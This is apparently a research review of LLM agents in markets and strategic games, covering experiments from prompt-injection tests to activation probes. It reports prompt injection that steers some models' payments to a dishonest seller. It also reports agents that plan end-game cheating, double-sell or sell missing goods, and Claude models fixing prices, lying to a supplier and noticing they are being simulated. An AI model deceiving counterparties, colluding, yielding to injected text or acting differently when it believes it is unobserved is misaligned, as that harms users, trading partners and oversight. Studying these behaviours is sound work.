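Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger form of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, also sent it extra payments in response to false credentials and reviews.

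Resisting false claims and waiting for other proposals appear to be separate skills. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to mislead, but it was also among the most likely to accept the first proposal it received.

### Sellers who plan to cheat before they leave

Online markets usually rely on ratings to keep sellers honest. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when GPT-4o controls both buyers and sellers. Only the seller knows an item's true quality before the sale, and buyers rate the seller afterwards.

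Prices were fixed so that sellers earned the most per sale by lying. A seller earned $6 from a low-quality item with a false description, $4 from an honestly described high-quality item and $1 from an honestly described low-quality one. The buyer of the falsely described item lost $4. A seller's only reason to be honest was the effect on future sales.

When the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted, all of them said they would cheat near the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer matter. About 63% planned to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings were visible. These figures measure only plans, but Lei and colleagues also saw sellers re-enter and sell falsely described goods. Cheating at the end is the best response to these payoffs, as defection is in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma.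 The exploitable players are the buyers, if they still trust a good record near the end of the market.

The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller of a falsely described high-quality item would lose $8. If buyers challenge with probability q, the seller earns on average

6 − 8q

from a false claim with a deposit, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Honesty therefore pays better once q exceeds one quarter. Sellers could still cheat without offering a deposit, so the scheme also depends on buyers preferring items that have one.

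| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely described sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' utility | 776 | 1,485 |

The deposits helped less when sellers received messages about a price war. Dishonest sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both averages are far below the 45.8 in the main experiment. Sellers could message each other in the price-war test but not in the main experiment, so communication may have reduced cheating more than the deposits did. The experiments used one model from 2024 and five runs per condition, so the results are better evidence about this set of rules than about markets in general.

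### What users risk by delegating

People who trade through an agent can also suffer from the agent's own misconduct. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market where agents list goods, negotiate, arrange delivery and rate each other. They first ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, with all the agents in a market running on the same model. They then copied each market and ran it for another week with 20 of its agents run by one of five models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and its commercial models GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

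The agents received ordinary instructions, targets with deadlines, or instructions to exploit other traders. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the agent had to keep track of its own promises. An agent might agree to sell the same phone for $200 in one conversation and $210 in another. Each deal can look sensible by itself, but the user can't honor both.

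Deadlines raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, but every model also made more attempts to sell the same item twice. Counting only deals would make the extra activity look like success.

Wang and colleagues also measured the share of sellers' agreed deals that were completed even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated. The share was 15.4% under ordinary instructions and 33.4% when agents were told to exploit others, with GPT-5.4 highest at 55.5%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly because sellers sold things they had never owned. A real seller would probably lose much of that money to refunds, or lose their account.

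A buyer's agent can also hurt its user by confirming a purchase before delivery or by revealing an address or phone number. The platform records a sale as complete once both sides confirm it, whether or not the goods arrived, so the researchers checked the deals against separate ownership records. They ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the ranking of models.

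### Simulating the other side before each offer

Some of these weaknesses might shrink if an agent tried out its offers before making them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this without retraining the model in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. They first had pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents bargain over the same kind of sale 20 times, with access to the full history. In most cases, an agent's rewards were about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

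The researchers also tried seven prompts, including ones that told the model to bargain in a cunning, desperate, fair or fully rational way, but none did best against every opponent. They proved that no single strategy can be a best response to every opponent in their games.

Their method adapts fictitious play, a classical procedure in which a player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing actions at their past frequencies and picks the best response. Suppose an item costs a seller $50, and a buyer has accepted $80 in half of past negotiations and $70 in nine out of ten. Asking $80 earns 0.5 × 30 = $15 on average, while asking $70 earns 0.9 × 20 = $18, so the seller should ask $70. If the player adds a suitable amount of random noise to its estimates, its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

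Exact sentences rarely recur in a negotiation, so counting them is useless. Liu and colleagues replace the counts with a second language model. Before each offer, the agent does the following:

1. The second model reads the past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent thinks of several strategies and drafts an offer for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for each draft against the simulated opponent.
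4. It sends the offer that led to the highest simulated reward.

The method significantly improved the agent's rewards over repeated play, both in price negotiations and in a game where two agents swap resources they value differently. It addresses the belief-action gap directly because the agent has to predict the other player's move and also compare what each offer would earn against that prediction, whereas simpler prompting asks only for the prediction.

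But the method needs many extra model calls per offer and a history with the same opponent, so it would not help a shopper who meets a seller once. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the classical procedure with exact calculations, not to the language version, which depends on how well one model can imitate another.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack.

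The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It often quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15 and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

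Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions told it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic introduced the newer models and better procedures together, so the results don't separate their effects, but it counts the procedures among the most useful changes.

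Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Because it ran on the same model as Claudius, it had many of the same weaknesses.

Customers could still fool the improved shop. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another customer convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Anthropic reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested Claudius in their newsroom also found ways to get free items from it.

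Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these failures, because Claudius treated customers more like friends than like people with opposing interests. That would also explain why models concede too much in simulated bargaining, but the shop experiments did not test this by changing the training.

### From generous shops to price cartels

Andon Labs also runs simulated shops, where newer Claude models have become much tougher traders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's single-player test, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models have machines at the same location, and Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

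In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

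Rivals could exploit the agreements themselves. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately dropped its own price to $2.14. If every customer buys from the cheapest machine, that one-cent cut gives Sol all the sales instead of a third.

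TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. An agent that keeps a deal without checking the other side's prices can lose sales.

The change from Claudius to these traders is only partly an improvement. An agent that refuses bad deals is harder to exploit, but one that fixes prices or invents competing bids could expose its owner to legal trouble. The comparison is also imperfect because the newer models ran simulated shops with no real customers. Petersson of Andon Labs explained in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that models sometimes recognise the simulation and consider this when making business decisions. They might therefore treat real customers differently.

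### Real goods and human checks

Most simulated markets leave out the law, reputations outside the market and people who can step in. In Project Vend, a human had to approve every purchase, and an employee stopped the illegal onion contract. Simulated price-fixing carries no risk of prosecution, and a seller who cheats in a simulation has no outside business to damage. These omissions can make cheating look more profitable than it would be in a real market. Simulations can also hide losses, because real opponents have more time and reason to look for weaknesses than scripted suppliers do.

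Project Vend, which used real money, provides evidence of an agent conceding too much and of customers persuading it with false claims. The evidence above for first-proposal bias, double-selling, planned exits and cartels comes only from simulations.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a weaker agent costs its user money. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told participants only afterwards which one was real. In that version, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then exchanged the goods.

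In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had found large gaps between agents in simulated consumer markets, along with overspending and unreasonable deals.

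Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But nobody exchanged goods or money in the versions with Haiku, so the evidence for its disadvantage is based on real people's belongings and preferences, not completed sales.

The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A user normally sees only the deal their own agent made, not the price a better negotiator would have got, so an agent could keep conceding too much without the user finding out.

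## Evidence from inside the models about why they fail

An agent that concedes too much may have misjudged what the other side would accept, or it may have judged correctly and conceded anyway. Its offers look the same in both cases, so to tell such causes apart, researchers examine what a model computes between reading the prompt and writing its answer.

For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula trained to predict some fact from a weighted sum of these numbers. To test whether a model tracks how often its opponent plays A, for example, researchers record its activations in thousands of games, fit the probe's weights on some of the games and check its predictions on the rest. The model doesn't change. If the predictions are good, the activations contain the information in a form that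 is easy to extract.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Steering tests whether it does by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers often add a multiple of the probe's weights, which pushes the activations towards those the model has when, for example, the opponent usually plays A. If the model then acts as it would against such an opponent, the information probably influences its choices.

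### Three games with hidden information

Sobotka and colleagues used both methods on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, open models from 2024 and 2025. The prompts asked for an action and nothing else. The models played three games:

- *Repeated matrix games.* The opponent chooses between A and B with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds. The payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10.
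- *Generalised Kuhn poker.* Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- *The Chameleon.* Three of the four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, knows only that it is one of 16. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

The researchers tried to read five hidden facts from the models' activations: the opponent's action probabilities, the equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. They call the resulting estimates internal beliefs. They also asked the models about the same facts directly to get their stated beliefs.

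### Activations more accurate than answers

The observation-belief gap is the difference between the true hidden state of a game and what the model represents internally or reports about it. Internal beliefs were closer to the truth than stated beliefs in four of the five tests. The exception was the secret word test, in which the researchers compared the activations with the model's representations of the 16 words instead of training a probe. This cruder method may explain the result.

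A probe could also succeed by doing the inference itself, from raw facts that the activations copy from the prompt. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and past actions. For Llama, this predictor came close to the probe at estimating the opponent's action probabilities, a task that takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart. The probe did well above chance at both, so Llama had already done part of the calculation.

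Internal beliefs became less accurate when the inference took more steps. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types. In the easiest version, the types differed only in how often they played A, and probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. In a harder version, each type played A at different rates in red and blue rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play, and accuracy was no better and sometimes close to chance. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the limits of a linear probe don't fully explain it.

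The opponent's first and most recent actions were also the easiest to recover from Llama's activations. In round 15, a probe learned to recover them after about 20 passes through the training data, but took longer to learn actions from the middle rounds. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They did not test this, and actions that are easier to recover do not necessarily influence the model's choice more.

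#### A belief update with numbers

Bayes' rule determines how far a new observation should move a belief. In one of the prompts, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Suppose both types are equally likely at the start. If the opponent plays A, this multiplies the odds in favour of the second type by

0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25

and raises its probability from 50% to 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. If the opponent then plays B, the odds change by a factor of 0.37 / 0.72 = 0.51, and the probability falls to 54%.

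The correct factor for an A is 2.25 in every round. Sobotka and colleagues therefore compared the logarithm of the factor by which the models' odds changed each time with the logarithm of the correct factor. Early in the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount. But the correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of those games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon.

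Llama's later updates were mostly too small. If a model moved only half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale, seeing an A would raise the probability in the example to 60% instead of 69%. An opponent could exploit such slow updating by building a reputation and then changing its behaviour, although the opponents in the matrix games never changed theirs.

### Good beliefs, poor actions

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games if it had played the best response to its own internal belief. For all three models, this would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. GPT-4 showed the same gap between belief and action when it predicted that its opponent would alternate but did not alternate itself.

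The 95% figure includes gains of any size, so Llama's average payoff better shows how much it lost. That payoff was only 34.4% of the way from random to optimal play. Acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The same pattern held for its stated beliefs, so most of the loss came from failing to act on its beliefs.

Many of these games hardly required a belief about the opponent. In about half of games with random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In Sobotka and colleagues' example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare its payoffs, whatever it predicts about the opponent.

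The information was still available when Llama chose its action. The opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30 of 80, just before the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. Yet steering beliefs had only a weak effect. In the matrix games, it shifted play towards how the model acts against the intended type of opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

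A preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. The model often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to its belief, but when B was the best response, it gave B a much lower probability that varied widely. Listing B first did not remove the preference for A, but stating the belief in the prompt weakened it.

#### The limits of probes and steering

Weak steering could mean that the belief has little influence on the choice, or that the probe has found only part of a larger representation that the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The payoff comparison holds either way, because it shows only that the activations contained enough information for much better play.

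Steering a model's choice directly can work much better than steering its beliefs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 92.5% by setting how strongly the activations at one layer pointed in a single direction.

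The same work shows that such findings can be fragile. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the search with new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction. Setting it to the same strength raised cooperation to no more than 51%. They also withdrew an earlier claim that a probe could read the equilibrium action from the activations, because the apparent signal came from mixing data from two versions of their code.

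### Commercial models and written reasoning

Companies do not give outsiders access to the activations of their commercial models, so the probe results come from open models. The largest that Sobotka and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters. For commercial models, they could only compare the models' stated beliefs with their actions. They tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning.

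GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by playing the best response to its stated belief in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, compared with 28.1% with three. The gap between its beliefs and actions had therefore largely closed in the simplest games but reopened with a third action. The model also had a letter bias, though it favoured B.

The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs and showed little letter bias. Their belief updates also got worse over time, but more slowly. Sobotka and colleagues report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unclear how much reasoning closes the belief-action gap. All three models predate the leading models of late 2026.

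Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model from 2025. The model played 250 Prisoner's Dilemma games of 30 rounds against five scripted opponents, with only the last ten rounds in the prompt. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked which kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. The table compares its answers before any reasoning and after all of it.

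| Opponent | Correct opponent, before | Correct opponent, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability that the model would cooperate, which is the best action. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong belief, the model had reached the correct belief earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. The model also expressed less doubt in later rounds, whether or not its belief was right.

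Some wrong answers were not mistakes in inference, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat opponent looks exactly like one that always defects. But the model's own defections helped produce that history, and it could have tested which opponent it faced by cooperating once.

The model's belief usually settled before its choice of action did. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defects, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The action typically settled at 98%.

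Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a tool that lists the words a model's activations are closest to producing. In one round, the tool listed words such as "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them. In 74% of rounds, it listed such words but the model never wrote them in its reasoning. However, the tool lists 20 candidates at every position, so related words will often turn up. The researchers did not alter these activations to find out whether they affected the model's choice.

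### Solving games larger than those in training

A model may also be unable to calculate a good strategy. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They gave it zero-sum games as unnamed tables of random payoffs and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. This avoids games the model may have memorised and lets it state the probabilities without having to choose moves at random.

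The score was the exploitability of the two strategies, averaged over the players and divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. A game counted as solved if at least one of four answers scored below 10%.

The researchers then trained copies of the model on games with two or three actions per player. Some copies imitated solutions from an exact solver, and others received a reward for low exploitability. For comparison, the last column shows the results of a simple rule that always picks the action with the best worst-case payoff.

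| Actions per player | Untrained | Trained on solutions | Trained on reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 100% | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 66% | 74% |
| 5 | 2% | 61% | 37% | 28% |
| 7 | 0% | 32% | 18% | 10% |

The untrained model did much worse than the simple rule, and adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success in the smallest games from 34% to 10%. Training carried over to larger games, but success fell as the games grew. These figures count the best of four answers, so they overstate how well the models do with a single answer. On its first answer alone, the model trained on solutions solved 33% of games with five actions and 12% of those with seven.

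With twelve actions per player, this model solved about 1% of games. To test whether the size of the table caused this, Nie and colleagues embedded three-action games in twelve-action tables. The model solved 95% of the games when the extra actions were ones a rational player would never use, but only 6% when the extra payoffs were random. The size of the table was therefore not the main obstacle.

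The model also had a separate problem writing out its answer. Training on games with three to five actions raised its success rate on seven-action games to 62%, but it could no longer produce a valid list of twelve probabilities. In another test, training it to write out its working restored valid lists in 93% of cases, but it still solved only 4% of the twelve-action games.

This ceiling applies to a 9-billion-parameter model with limited extra training. Frontier models broke even against equilibrium play in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games, so they can find good strategies in at least some unfamiliar games.

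### Weighing the explanations

Sobotka and colleagues' results for matrix games mostly contradict the idea that models play worst where their beliefs are least accurate, as they should if faulty beliefs were the main cause of bad play. When the prompt in the opponent-type experiment always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the hardest condition, where its activations revealed the least about the opponent's type, though that prompt also contained fewer candidate strategies that could mislead the model. Faulty beliefs probably matter more against opponents that react. In the tit-for-tat games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran, the model tended to cooperate when its belief was right and defect when it was wrong, but this correlation does not show that the beliefs caused the choices.

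If models fail to act on their beliefs, a model can have an accurate belief and still play badly. The payoff comparison tests this directly and supports it for the three open models. Bargaining experiments fit the same pattern. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the agents' actual preferences did. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make the agreements more efficient. This explanation places the loss between belief and action but does not fully account for it, since letter bias causes only part of the gap.

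#### Greedy choice

A greedy player sticks with the best option it has found so far instead of trying others. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models from 2024 for this behavior in a task with no opponent. At each of 50 steps, the model pressed one of several buttons whose average rewards it did not know.

With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 65% of them on average. When the researchers had it try every button first, most of its loss disappeared and it did almost as well as a standard algorithm for this problem. This suggests that the model did poorly mainly because it was bad at deciding when to explore.

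The model also showed a larger knowing-doing gap than the poker models did. The researchers asked it to calculate a score for each button, including a bonus for buttons it had rarely tried. It identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

Greedy choice could explain why a model never tests whether an opponent would return to cooperation, but it does not explain the bad play in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, where the prompt includes all the payoffs and the model has nothing to gain from exploring.

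#### Training that favours the likeliest answer

If training teaches models to give the single most likely answer, they should be able to describe a mixed strategy but fail to carry it out, and the failure should grow with further training. Jang and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-2 and found that the failure did grow. This is good evidence for this explanation of the failure to randomise, at least in that model.

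This explanation does not account for the belief-action gap in matrix games, because a single action is normally best against an opponent with fixed probabilities, so a tendency to settle on one answer should do no harm. The observation-belief gap also appeared in most tests of Qwen3 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so that training is probably not its main cause.

#### Training to be agreeable

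Assistants learn partly from human ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If this training makes them poor negotiators, they should concede more than the base models they were built from. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable may explain their early concessions, but other explanations fit equally well.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model acting as a buyer first offered its target price of $209 for an item listed at $275, then accepted the full $275. After training on negotiation, the model held out for better terms. This shows that further training can reduce the model's tendency to concede, but it doesn't show what caused that tendency.

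*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests where sycophancy comes from by comparing base models with the assistants built from them. When a user challenged an answer without giving a reason, the assistants gave it up more often than the base models, which mostly kept it. The experiment tested question answering, not bargaining.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that assistant training had weakened the tendency to cooperate, which was stronger in the raw version of Llama-3-8B than in the assistant. In larger models, cooperation depended on the actions' names. Three models that always cooperated when the actions were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect" did so only 36% to 52% of the time when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". Among the assistants that Affonso tested, cooperation ranged from almost none to 71.5% for Claude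 Opus 4.6, so assistant training does not make all models cooperative.

Training models to be agreeable therefore remains a plausible explanation for why they give way under pressure, but it doesn't explain their cooperation in general well. A more direct test would be to have base models and their assistant versions bargain over the same goods.
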